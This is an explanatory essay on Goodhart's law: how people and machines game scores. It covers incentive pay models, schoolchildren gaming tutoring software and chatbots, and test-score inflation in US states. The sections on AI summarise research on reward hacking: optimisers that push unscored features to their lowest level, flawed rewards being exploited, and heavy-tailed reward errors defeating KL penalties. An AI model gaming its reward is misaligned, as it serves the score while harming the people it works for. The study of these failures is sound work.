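A score that gives care only half its proper weight still achieves 90%, which suggests that a typing formula with a roughly sensible penalty for mistakes may be good enough. In the last row, each unit of reward adds one unit of speed and removes two units of care, so any positive reward leaves the employer worse off. Mathematically, the best rate is −0.2, but a negative rate rewards low scores, which a typist could get by not typing, so in practice the best rate is zero.

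Risk reduces the value further. A typist who dislikes an unpredictable income needs compensation for random errors in the score, so the employer does better with a weaker reward. Budde shows that the two losses multiply. If noise alone would halve the value, and scoring only speed would also halve it, the employer gets only a quarter of the value from a noisy speed score.

The angle between score and goal is a reliable guide only in a narrow case. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, compares scores with the same ratio of signal to noise. A score that points exactly at the goal is sure to be the best of them only if all tasks are equally difficult and work on one doesn't make another easier or harder. Budde gives an example in which the employer values one task but the score rewards two. The 45-degree angle implies that half the value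 is attainable, but the distorted score secures three-quarters, because each task makes the other easier and even the ideal worker would do some of both. If the worker dislikes risk enough, this score even beats an undistorted one with the same ratio of signal to noise. The relevant angle is the one between the effort people actually make and the effort they ought to make, which depends on how hard the tasks are for them as well as on the score.

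### Features missing from the score

In these pay models, the employer can weaken a reward that does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens if a machine keeps raising a fixed score for as long as it can. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the machine's score includes only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources, so the machine eventually cannot increase one without reducing another.

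If the machine settles at a final state, every feature missing from the score will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing feature were above that level, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that counts. That would raise the score, so the machine could not have settled yet. The machine reduces the missing features because no other source of resources is left.

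Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. To represent limited attention and screen space, the model requires the squares of these four quantities to add up to no more than 100. The designers score only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

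Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. By then the score has risen from 2 to 10. If no quantity can fall below zero, the score peaks at about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The total is then also about 14.1, less than at the start. Anyone who checked the system when the total was 20 would have concluded that the score was working well.

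Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features as the score, and each pair eventually left the designers worse off than at the start. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which this must happen. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one feature missing from the score must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the first condition to hold, since each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being hurts more. If both conditions hold, the designers end up below any given level of value, provided the missing feature can fall low enough.

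The theorem describes where the machine ends up but doesn't establish when raising the score starts to do harm. A weak optimiser might stop near the point of greatest benefit. The theorem also assumes that every feature competes for resources. A feature left out of the score need not decline if it takes no resources to maintain or if it rises along with the scored ones.

Two changes to the model can prevent the damage. The machine could leave every feature missing from the score unchanged, although it is hard to protect features that nobody has listed. Or the person could keep replacing the score with one based on whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees progress only if the machine changes the world much more slowly than the person reacts and never wastes resources. If it might waste them, the person can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately.

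### When any flaw leaves a loophole

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate whether a score can leave things out and still be safe to pursue. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing what to do in each situation. Two reward functions are *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected total of one reward and lower the expected total of the other. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*. If the score and the true goal form an unhackable pair, switching to a policy with a higher expected score may not help the goal, but it won't harm it.

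Their example is a robot that can clean any of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less (1 against 2). A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a choice of rooms with a higher score is never worth less than one with a lower score.

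This safety disappears once the robot can choose its actions at random. Suppose that under one policy the robot always cleans the kitchen, which scores 0 and is worth 1. Under another, it tosses a coin and either cleans only the attic or does nothing, which on average scores ½ and is worth ½. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers the value, so the pair is hackable.

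Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in every environment with a finite number of situations and actions. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions possibly counting for less. A designer can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits by adjusting the policy's action probabilities. Each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If these directions differ for two rewards, some small change moves partly along one and partly against the other, raising the first reward and lowering the second. The only exceptions are when the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order, or when one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected reward.

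The geometry resembles Baker's, but the standard is much stricter. In the typing example, a score 18 degrees from the goal secures 90% of the value, yet any angle above zero makes a pair of rewards hackable. This remains true when only policies that score nearly as high as possible are considered, because slight changes are still possible within that set. If only a finite list of policies is considered, and at least two of them behave differently, then every goal has some unhackable score that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal.

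Hackability means only that a harmful switch between policies exists somewhere. The definition counts cases in which a high-value policy has a low score, even if no learning algorithm would ever find that policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest weighting each case by how likely the optimiser is to encounter it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids part of this problem by applying the definition to just two policies, the best one under the current reward and a reference policy. It proves that its method produces a reward that is unhackable between those two.

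### Picking the highest of many noisy scores

A score can also mislead when nobody is trying to game it. Suppose typists' true speeds average 50 words a minute with a standard deviation of 10, and luck on a single test adds or subtracts an error with the same standard deviation. Half the variation in scores is then luck. If both speed and error follow a bell curve, the best estimate of a typist's true speed is halfway between the typist's score and the average, so someone who scores 80 probably types at about 65.

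An employer who tests many typists and hires the top scorer is therefore selecting partly for luck. The table gives the average result, first with ordinary luck alone and then with a timer fault added. The fault affects one test in 1,000, at random, and makes the program record 300 words a minute.

| Typists tested | Winner's score, no faults | Winner's true speed, no faults | Winner's true speed, with faults |
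|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 61 |
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 66 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | 50 |

If the timers all work, testing more people is worthwhile because it finds faster typists, even though it widens the gap between the winner's score and actual speed. If timers can fail, testing more people eventually makes the result worse. Among 10,000 typists, at least one timer will almost certainly fail and produce the top score, so the winner is chosen at random.

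The difference comes from the tail of the error distribution, which describes how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) uses the standard definition of a heavy tail, in which the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. When independent quantities with heavy tails add up to something very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because several are fairly large. The faulty timer stops at 300, so its tail isn't strictly heavy, but it has the same effect here. An extreme score is therefore weak evidence of skill if the errors have a heavier tail than the skill does, but it can be genuine if skill has the heavier tail.

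El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form applies. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops earlier work's assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal, and grades the effect by strength.

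Independence often fails when people game a score. Suppose the one test in 1,000 that goes wrong does so because the applicant presses random keys and the program ignores mistakes. The largest errors then belong to people who can't type. An employer who tested 10,000 applicants would probably hire one of these people, which is worse than choosing an applicant at random.

Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard in AI. Developers who train a language model on a learned reward often penalise it for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that this penalty doesn't solve the problem when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. In other cases the true value grows without limit even though the reward is somewhat wrong.

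### How often the conditions hold

We can't tell from a proof whether a particular school, employer or AI developer meets its conditions. For typing, the answer may depend on how long one waits. Zhang and colleagues' volunteers had to trade speed against care within a single session, but Viola DuFrain's students practised for speed first and reportedly cut their errors later. Over a whole course, D might be close to zero or even negative.

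Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and its agents don't become more skilled with practice. It is therefore of little use for judging whether chasing a score holds a skill back. The closest thing to a skill in the model is a machine whose condition nobody can measure. Strong rewards for output lead an employee to neglect the machine, but a worker who owns it has a reason to look after it. Typists own their skill in much the same way, so those who expect to need it later have some reason not to neglect it while chasing a flawed score.

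Evidence from business contracts fits the models. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examines the contracts of managers at car dealerships. Firms appeared to base the main bonus on the measure that did best on risk, distortion and resistance to manipulation, and to use other measures to balance it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of extra sales while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus. Such contracts suggest that employers worry about neglected work, but they do not show how much of it a stronger bonus would have caused.

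Skalse and colleagues cite experiments on AI systems in which Pan and colleagues built faulty rewards by hand and found that optimising them led to hacking in five of nine settings. Because the researchers chose the faults, the proportion is weak evidence about rewards in general. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any imperfect reward is hackable, but they also wrote in 2022 that developers had so far usually been able to avoid hacking in practice, with some care.

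The condition on tails may be the hardest to check, because the errors that matter are rare. A designer who tested the faulty typing program on 100 people would have less than a 10% chance of seeing the timer fail even once.

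## Learning software: classroom observation and randomised trials

The formal models barely cover skills that grow with practice. Tutoring software is a good place to study these skills because it records every answer a pupil gives, and researchers can set an ordinary test afterwards to find out what the pupil learned. The score is progress through the exercises, and the intended goal is for the pupil to understand the mathematics.

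### Getting the answer without working it out

Tutoring programs usually break a problem into steps and tell pupils at once whether each answer is right. Pupils who get stuck can ask for hints. Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Assistance on Gamers*, describe how this works in ASSISTments, an online homework system. The first hint gives the opening step, the second works through a similar problem, and the third gives the full solution. Pupils can try as many answers as they like but can't move on until they enter the correct one.

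These features help pupils who want to learn. Immediate feedback keeps them from practising a mistake, and the last hint helps a pupil who would otherwise spend the rest of the lesson on one step. The same features let a pupil finish without learning anything, by clicking through the hints or guessing until the program accepts an answer. A designer can't simply remove the last hint, because some pupils need it, and they request it with the same button as pupils who don't want to think.

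Many programs also use mastery learning, which holds pupils back until they can answer correctly at the first attempt. Baker and colleagues point out that pupils can still game these programs, because the software eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, and some teachers move pupils on to keep them from falling too far behind the class. A patient pupil can therefore advance without learning the material.

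In *Gaming the System*, a look back at this research, Ryan Baker traces the first report of the behaviour to 1973, when computers taught pupils by teletype. A high-school student later called it "sleazing", a word too rude for most journals, so Baker held a contest for a better name. Desney Tan won with "gaming the system". Baker adds that pupils told by a teacher to stop gaming typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away. When a colleague brought pupils into her laboratory, they stopped when asked, so laboratory studies may make the problem look easier to solve than it is.

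### What observers saw in five classrooms

In a 2004 study, Baker and colleagues observed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 during a two-lesson unit on drawing scatterplots. An observer watched each pupil in a fixed order for 20 seconds at a time, out of the corner of an eye while appearing to look at someone else. This produced 563 observations, about eight per pupil. The pupils' average score rose from 40% on a test before they used the software to 71% on another test afterwards.

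Gaming accounted for 3% of the observations, and the observers saw 24% of the pupils do it at least once. Pupils who gamed more often tended to score lower on the later test (correlation −0.38). This correlation was about as strong as those between the later test and the earlier test (0.32) or general achievement in the course (0.36). It was still −0.34 after the researchers controlled for both. Chatting about other things accounted for 11% of the observations, but its correlation with the later test was weaker (−0.19) and not statistically significant.

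The eight pupils who gamed most, each in more than 10% of their observations, had all scored 17% or less on the first test. Baker and colleagues compared them with the 24 pupils who had scored in the same range but whom the observers never saw gaming.

| Pupils with low first scores | Number | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent gamers | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 24 | 7% | 68% |

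The frequent gamers still learned a good deal, but they gained 36 points while the others gained 61. If gaming made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten (p = 0.10). The figures imply a 95% confidence interval from 5 points in the gamers' favour to 53 points against them.

Another limitation is that only about 17 of the 563 observations (three per cent) recorded gaming. The observers saw 17 different pupils gaming, so they must have caught most of them only once. Whether a pupil counted as a frequent gamer therefore depended partly on how many times an observer happened to look. Random errors of this kind usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, so the true correlation could be stronger than −0.38.

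However, more observations wouldn't show that gaming caused the low scores. Pupils who often talked to a teacher or classmate about the mathematics also did worse on the later test (−0.24), even after the same adjustment for earlier achievement. This is probably because pupils who find the material hard ask for more help, rather than because asking for help hinders learning. The pupils who talked about the work most were also more likely to game. Comparing only pupils with low first scores doesn't solve this problem, because a test that nearly everyone fails can't distinguish a child who is about to understand scatterplots from one who is completely lost.

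Baker and colleagues suggested two explanations. Gaming might be a sign that a pupil cares about performing well rather than learning, in which case the pupil would learn less even when not gaming. Or pupils might game on the steps they find hardest, and so skip the practice they most need. Chatting to a neighbour only delays that practice, because the pupil still has to come back to the difficult step.

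### Harmful and harmless gaming

A follow-up by Baker, Roll and colleagues, *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?*, found little support for the first explanation. They gave a questionnaire to 102 pupils using the same scatterplot lesson. Pupils who said they preferred problems that made them look good gamed no more than anyone else. They worked more slowly, made slightly fewer mistakes and learned about as much as the others. Pupils who gamed in the harmful way tended to like computers and the tutor less, although both correlations were weak, at about −0.2. Some of these pupils may have cared more about getting out of the lesson than about getting a high score.

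By then the researchers had trained a program to detect gaming from records of pupils' actions. It could distinguish pupils who gamed and failed to learn from those who gamed but learned anyway, although the two groups looked identical to human observers. The first group tended to game on the hardest steps. The second group may have been skipping material they already knew, in which case they missed little learning by asking for the answers. Among the 102 pupils, harmful gaming had a correlation of −0.33 with the later test score after controlling for the earlier one, while the other kind had no significant correlation with it.

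Gaming also looks different from one program to the next. In *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection*, Huang, Dang and colleagues applied a detector that had worked well elsewhere to 129 students using an algebra tutor. It labelled 18% of their actions as gaming, compared with 3.5% and 6.8% in earlier studies, and its labels were essentially uncorrelated with learning (−0.02). In one version of the tutor, students who gamed more scored higher. Students guessed more when they could pick from a drop-down menu, and the menu problems came late in that version, so the ablest students reached more of them and appeared to game the most.

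Huang and colleagues fixed this by comparing each student with others on the same kind of problem, so that guessing counts for more where few people guess. The new measure was more closely related to poor learning in three sets of data, but Huang's team had treated that relationship as the test of a good measure. Baker's team had similarly sorted gaming into harmful and harmless partly by whether pupils learned. Both methods are useful for deciding which pupils need help, but they are weaker evidence that gaming is bad for learning, because researchers who pick a measure for its link with low scores can expect to find that link again.

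### Trying to stop it

Vanacore and colleagues review several attempts to discourage gaming. In one, the software told pupils to ask for hints only when they needed them and made them wait ten seconds for each. Pupils asked for fewer hints but did no better overall. Those who knew least may have benefited, but the sample was small and the result fell just short of statistical significance. Two other studies showed pupils graphs of their own behaviour, which reduced gaming, perhaps because the graphs reminded them that the software was recording them. Neither study checked whether pupils learned more, and pupils could presumably game the graphs too.

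An animated dog had better results in an experiment that Baker and colleagues published in 2006. The dog looked pleased when pupils made an effort and frustrated when they gamed, and the software gave them extra work on the material they had gamed. Pupils with the dog gamed less and scored higher on a later test than pupils without it. This was the only intervention in the review with a significant effect on learning. The extra work may have mattered more than the dog's expressions, since it made pupils go back to what they had skipped.

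Baker and colleagues warned in 2004 that making software harder to game could start an arms race with pupils and hurt the majority who use hints properly. They also raised the possibility that gaming is only a symptom, so a redesign might stop it without improving learning.

Researchers have used a large randomised trial to examine both concerns. It involved 52 teachers at ten schools in the south-eastern United States and randomly assigned each pupil to one of four programs for nine half-hour sessions of algebra. Two groups worked through the same 218 problems in ASSISTments. One had immediate hints and feedback, while the other could submit only one answer per problem and saw hints and results after finishing the whole set. The other two groups used game-like programs. In From Here to There!, pupils drag symbols to turn one expression into another. DragonBox hides the algebra in puzzles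 about freeing a dragon from a box and gradually introduces ordinary symbols.

Only the pupils with immediate hints could game in the usual way, so Vanacore and colleagues estimated how much each pupil in the other groups would have gamed. They found which characteristics recorded before the trial, such as marks on the state mathematics test, were associated with gaming among the pupils with immediate hints, and used these to make predictions for the rest. Because pupils were assigned to groups at random, the predictions should work about equally well in all the groups.

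Their first analysis compared immediate with delayed help, and a later one covered all four programs and 1,976 pupils. The table shows the later results in standard deviations of the final algebra test, with immediate help as the baseline. Each percentage is the estimated probability that the true effect is above or below zero.

| Program | Effect on a pupil with an average tendency to game | Effect on a pupil with a strong tendency | Probability that the effect changes in this direction |
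|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed help | −0.10 (98% likely to be negative) | 0.00 | 90% |
| From Here to There! | +0.01 (63% likely to be positive) | −0.07 | 91% |
| DragonBox | +0.08 (96% likely to be positive) | +0.12 | 71% |

A strong tendency here means about 2.7 times the average pupil's odds of gaming at any given moment. Only the roughly 5% of pupils above that level may have benefited from delayed help. For most pupils it probably did slight harm, as Baker and colleagues had feared. DragonBox seems to have helped pupils whether or not they were inclined to game, while From Here to There! probably left those most inclined to game a little worse off than ordinary exercises would have. The researchers had predicted that gamers would benefit from both programs. They suggest that the more abstract goals of From Here to There! may have frustrated pupils who were already struggling, but the trial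 compared whole programs and can't show which feature made the difference.

The results also suggest that pupils with a strong tendency to game do worse mostly because of something other than gaming, which may itself be a symptom. With immediate help, these pupils scored about half a standard deviation lower than average pupils, even after allowing for earlier scores. With delayed help, they could neither look up the solution nor keep guessing, yet they still scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower. However, delayed help may not have prevented all gaming, because a pupil who doesn't want to work can still type in anything and move on.

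Software that tracks every action also finds far more gamers than an observer can. In this trial the detector labelled about 5% of 20-second clips as gaming, not much more than the 3% that Baker and colleagues recorded, but it flagged 94% of pupils at least once. Observers in the 2004 study checked each pupil only eight times, so many of the pupils "never seen gaming" had probably done some.

### AI help with practice problems

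Chatbots give pupils a much quicker way to get an answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. In each session, students worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, then sat an exam without any help. During practice, one group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model. A second group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions, written with teachers' advice, to give hints rather than answers, and a third had no AI.

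| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without help, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) convert the exam results to −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor.

The exam served as an audit test, and the students without AI were the comparison group. GPT Tutor raised practice scores more than GPT Base did and caused no measurable harm, while GPT Base left students less skilled than they would have been without it.

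An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adds that students often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, without noticing that they were learning less. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. A more accurate model would presumably have raised the practice scores further, but it wouldn't have made copying a better way to learn.

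Bastani and colleagues varied the tool but not the reward. Their results show what can happen when people get an easy way to raise a score, but not what happens when the score starts to matter more. Some students may have copied answers just to finish sooner.

Several later studies found a similar gap. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, gave some of 148 students an AI tutor that reviewed their mathematical proofs. Their homework improved significantly but their exam results did not, though a sample that small could miss a modest change. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance in mathematics and reading while they had it. After it was removed, they did worse and gave up sooner than people who had never used it. The paper also analyses millions of interactions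 on a commercial mathematics platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. These students were not assigned to use AI, so the conclusion rests on comparing problems that were easier for a chatbot to answer with those that were harder for it, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

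### When AI helped people learn

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. Everyone then took a test without help, and returned about a week later for another test and another essay. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first test and 0.21 higher on the second. Their later essays, written without AI, were also better.

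The results varied with how students used the AI. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things, and they were still ahead a week later, though the difference was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. About 9% had it do the work for them. Graders rated these students' first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, and their later essays slightly below. This is the same pattern as with GPT Base, but it comes from only about seven people, who chose how to use the AI.

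Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers steered people towards one use or another. Contractor and Reyes found six, including the Turkish trial. In four, tools or instructions that made learners do more of the thinking raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, they made no clear difference.

Time may explain much of the remaining disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups 35 minutes in a room with little else to do, and the groups spent about the same time on the task. At home, saving time is one of the main reasons to use AI. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users did as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework, and the losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest. They therefore don't claim that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

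Supervision can also make AI tutoring safer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message the AI drafted and sent 76.4% of them with at most two characters changed. Pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The result is weak evidence of how pupils would use an unsupervised chatbot, because the tutors could stop the AI from giving away answers.

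Students are poor judges of how much AI improves their test scores. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had no AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual effect was 3.9 points. Learners who see their practice scores rise have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Points and leaderboards

Language apps often reward practice with points. Duolingo ranks its users in leagues by the points they earn, which should encourage them to practise more. *When gamification goes too far*, an article in the newsletter Links I Would Gchat You, describes users who run bots or browser extensions to answer the questions, or who get through exercises with their phone's speech recognition. More users repeat whatever earns the most points for the least effort, which they call "XP farming". One user who writes about the technique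 has repeatedly won the top league.

A leaderboard can also become a poor measure of learning when nobody is trying to game it. Duoplanet's *Has Duolingo finally fixed XP* reports that after Duolingo introduced new bonuses, a lesson that earned 25 points at the start of a session could earn over 100 ten minutes later. Its writer rose quickly through the leagues "without changing my learning habits". Both accounts are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and neither writer tested what anyone had learned.

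*Counting days is a spacing incentive*, a field experiment with students preparing for an exam, gives better evidence that the choice of what to count matters. Researchers counted how many practice questions one group answered and how many days another group practised. Students adapted to whatever was being counted, much as the typists changed how they typed when the payment rule changed.

| What researchers counted | Days practised | Questions answered | Final exam |
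|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 17.3 | 392.5 | 81.7% |
| Days | 38.5 | 415.0 | 85.3% |

Both groups answered roughly the same number of questions, but the second spread them over more than twice as many days and scored 3.6 points higher in the exam. The difference was only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 7. Students in the first group broke no rule and did real practice, but they crammed it into fewer days, which a count of questions gave them no reason to avoid.

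## Schools and public services: rewarded scores checked against unrewarded ones

The trials of learning software could end with an examination that nobody had much reason to game. When governments reward schools for examination results, schools do have a reason to game them, so measuring what pupils have learned requires an audit test, a separate test with no rewards attached.

Pupils who have become better at mathematics should improve on both the rewarded test and the unrewarded one. If their scores rise much faster on the rewarded test, researchers suspect *score inflation*, a rise in scores without a matching rise in skill.

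In the United States the usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which officials give to samples of pupils every few years. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) gives three reasons why NAEP suits this purpose. It produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so teachers gain nothing by preparing pupils for it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so the whole test can cover far more of the subject than one child could get through. Trained consultants run it instead of classroom teachers.

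Any test can include only a sample of a subject. In Education Week (2008), the American testing researcher Daniel Koretz compares this to a political poll, which samples a small number of voters. A poll would fail badly if a candidate knew which thousand people the pollster was going to call and campaigned only among them. Similarly, teachers who can predict what will be on a test can concentrate on that material.

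### What a gap between two tests can mean

Scores on two tests of the same subject can rise by different amounts even when nobody has coached or cheated, because the tests may weight topics differently. Suppose pupils really improve by 20 points in arithmetic and not at all in geometry. Scores on a state test that is three-quarters arithmetic will rise by 15 points, and scores on an audit test that is three-quarters geometry will rise by 5.

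Now suppose teachers made time for arithmetic by cutting geometry lessons, and pupils got 12 points worse at geometry as a result. The state test would rise by 12 points and the audit test would fall by 4. The state result would be fair evidence that pupils were better at arithmetic, but misleading evidence that they were better at mathematics overall. Whether a score is inflated therefore depends partly on what people conclude from it.

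Koretz argues that scores can become inflated even on a state test aligned with the state's curriculum. A perfectly aligned test still leaves out most of the curriculum, and teachers under pressure have a reason to neglect whatever it leaves out. He accepts that content matters, and defenders of state tests can argue that scores should rise faster on a test written for the state's own curriculum than on a national one.

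Pupils may also make less effort on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues argue that this shouldn't distort a comparison of gains. If low effort lowers NAEP scores by 5 points every year, the change from one year to the next is unaffected. But the comparison is distorted if effort changes. If a school system starts holding back pupils who fail the rewarded test, pupils have a new reason to concentrate on it, and their scores can jump without any change in what they know.

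The way officials report results can also create a gap. In *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn that many comparisons confuse the trend in scores with the choice of pass mark or scale. If scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations, the pass rate rises from 50% to 58% on a test with its pass mark at the average, but only from 2.3% to 3.6% on a test with its pass mark two standard deviations higher. The same improvement looks six times as large on the easier test. Klein and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing average scores in standard deviations.

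Finally, the results of an audit test depend on which pupils take it. In Kentucky, the average NAEP reading score of fourth-graders (aged about 9 or 10) rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. Wise points out that the share of pupils excluded because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9% over the same period. If the extra excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below the others, leaving them out accounts for about 2 of the 5.9 points gained.

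### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Kentucky began rewarding and penalising schools based on a new state test in the early 1990s. In 1998, *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, a RAND report by Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared gains on that test with gains on NAEP. The table gives these gains in standard deviations.

| Kentucky pupils | State test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading, 1992–94 | 0.76 | −0.03 |
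| Grade 4 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Grade 8 mathematics, 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

A rise of three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years would take an average pupil past about a quarter of the others. Reading scores on NAEP, the national test, did not rise. Koretz told Education Week that the NAEP results had shown the state's reading gains to be "bogus". In mathematics, pupils improved on NAEP, but by about a quarter as much as on the state test.

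Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed Kentucky teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to practice and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Pupils in Texas had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' appraisals and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Klein and colleagues found that between 1994 and 1998, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP, a national test without these stakes, they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, and much of that improvement was nationwide.

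The two tests also gave different results on inequality. On the state test, the gap between black and white pupils shrank substantially. On NAEP, the gap widened slightly and by 1998 was about twice as large as on the state test. One innocent explanation for part of this difference, which Klein and colleagues mention, is that the state test may have been too easy for some pupils to show how far ahead they were. But an easy test would also have hidden some of the improvement among strong pupils, so the true excess of state gains over NAEP gains would have been even larger.

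Klein and colleagues found the problem by accident during a different project, in which they gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. As expected, pupils who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. The researchers then compared the schools' average scores, which usually agree more closely across tests than pupils' scores do because individual luck averages out.

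| Pair of tests | Correlation between pupils' scores | Correlation between school averages |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mathematics and outside science | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| State mathematics and outside mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| State mathematics and state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

A school's average on the state mathematics test did not predict its average on an outside mathematics test, but it predicted its average on the state reading test very well. Something at the school level was raising or lowering both state results together. Poverty, which usually predicts school averages well, did so on the outside tests but hardly at all on the state tests. Schools with many poor pupils did unexpectedly well on the state mathematics test, which would fit reports that low-scoring schools spent the most time preparing for it.

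With only twenty schools, the usual formula gives a range of about −0.4 to 0.5 for the 0.02 and about 0.5 to 0.9 for the 0.78. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the schools came from one part of Texas and were not chosen to represent the state.

The study appeared two weeks before a presidential election in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. An earlier report from the same institute had praised Texas for its results on NAEP, the national test, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent contradiction. The two findings are compatible, because a state can do well on NAEP and still exaggerate its progress on its own test.

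The Texas figures also show that an inflated score does not establish harm. Between fourth and eighth grade, white pupils in Texas gained 56 points in mathematics on NAEP, compared with 54 nationally. Black pupils gained 50 both in Texas and nationally, and Hispanic pupils gained 47 compared with 49. If pressure from the state test had badly damaged mathematics learning, Texas pupils should have fallen behind the rest of the country. Fourth-grade mathematics also improved considerably faster in Texas than elsewhere.

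In 1996, Chicago began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum test score to move up, and it put schools with very low scores on probation. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores on the rewarded test then rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, well above the earlier trend and the trend in similar cities. Younger pupils did no better on a separate state test with low stakes. Jacob looked at individual questions and concluded that the gains came largely from skills specific to the test and from pupils trying harder. Part of the gap between the two tests was therefore probably due to changes in effort as well as coaching.

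### How schools raised the scores

The mildest method is to teach more of what the test covers and less of everything else. Jacob found that Chicago teachers moved time away from science and social studies, which counted for little. Children taught this way may learn more reading and mathematics, so their scores in those subjects can be accurate, but they learn less in subjects the test doesn't cover.

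Coaching goes further by teaching pupils about the test itself. In Texas, officials published the questions after each examination, and the next year's questions closely resembled them in wording, diagrams and topics. Some schools hired contractors to help them prepare. A pupil who has practised one kind of question many times may be able to answer it but not solve the same problem in a different form.

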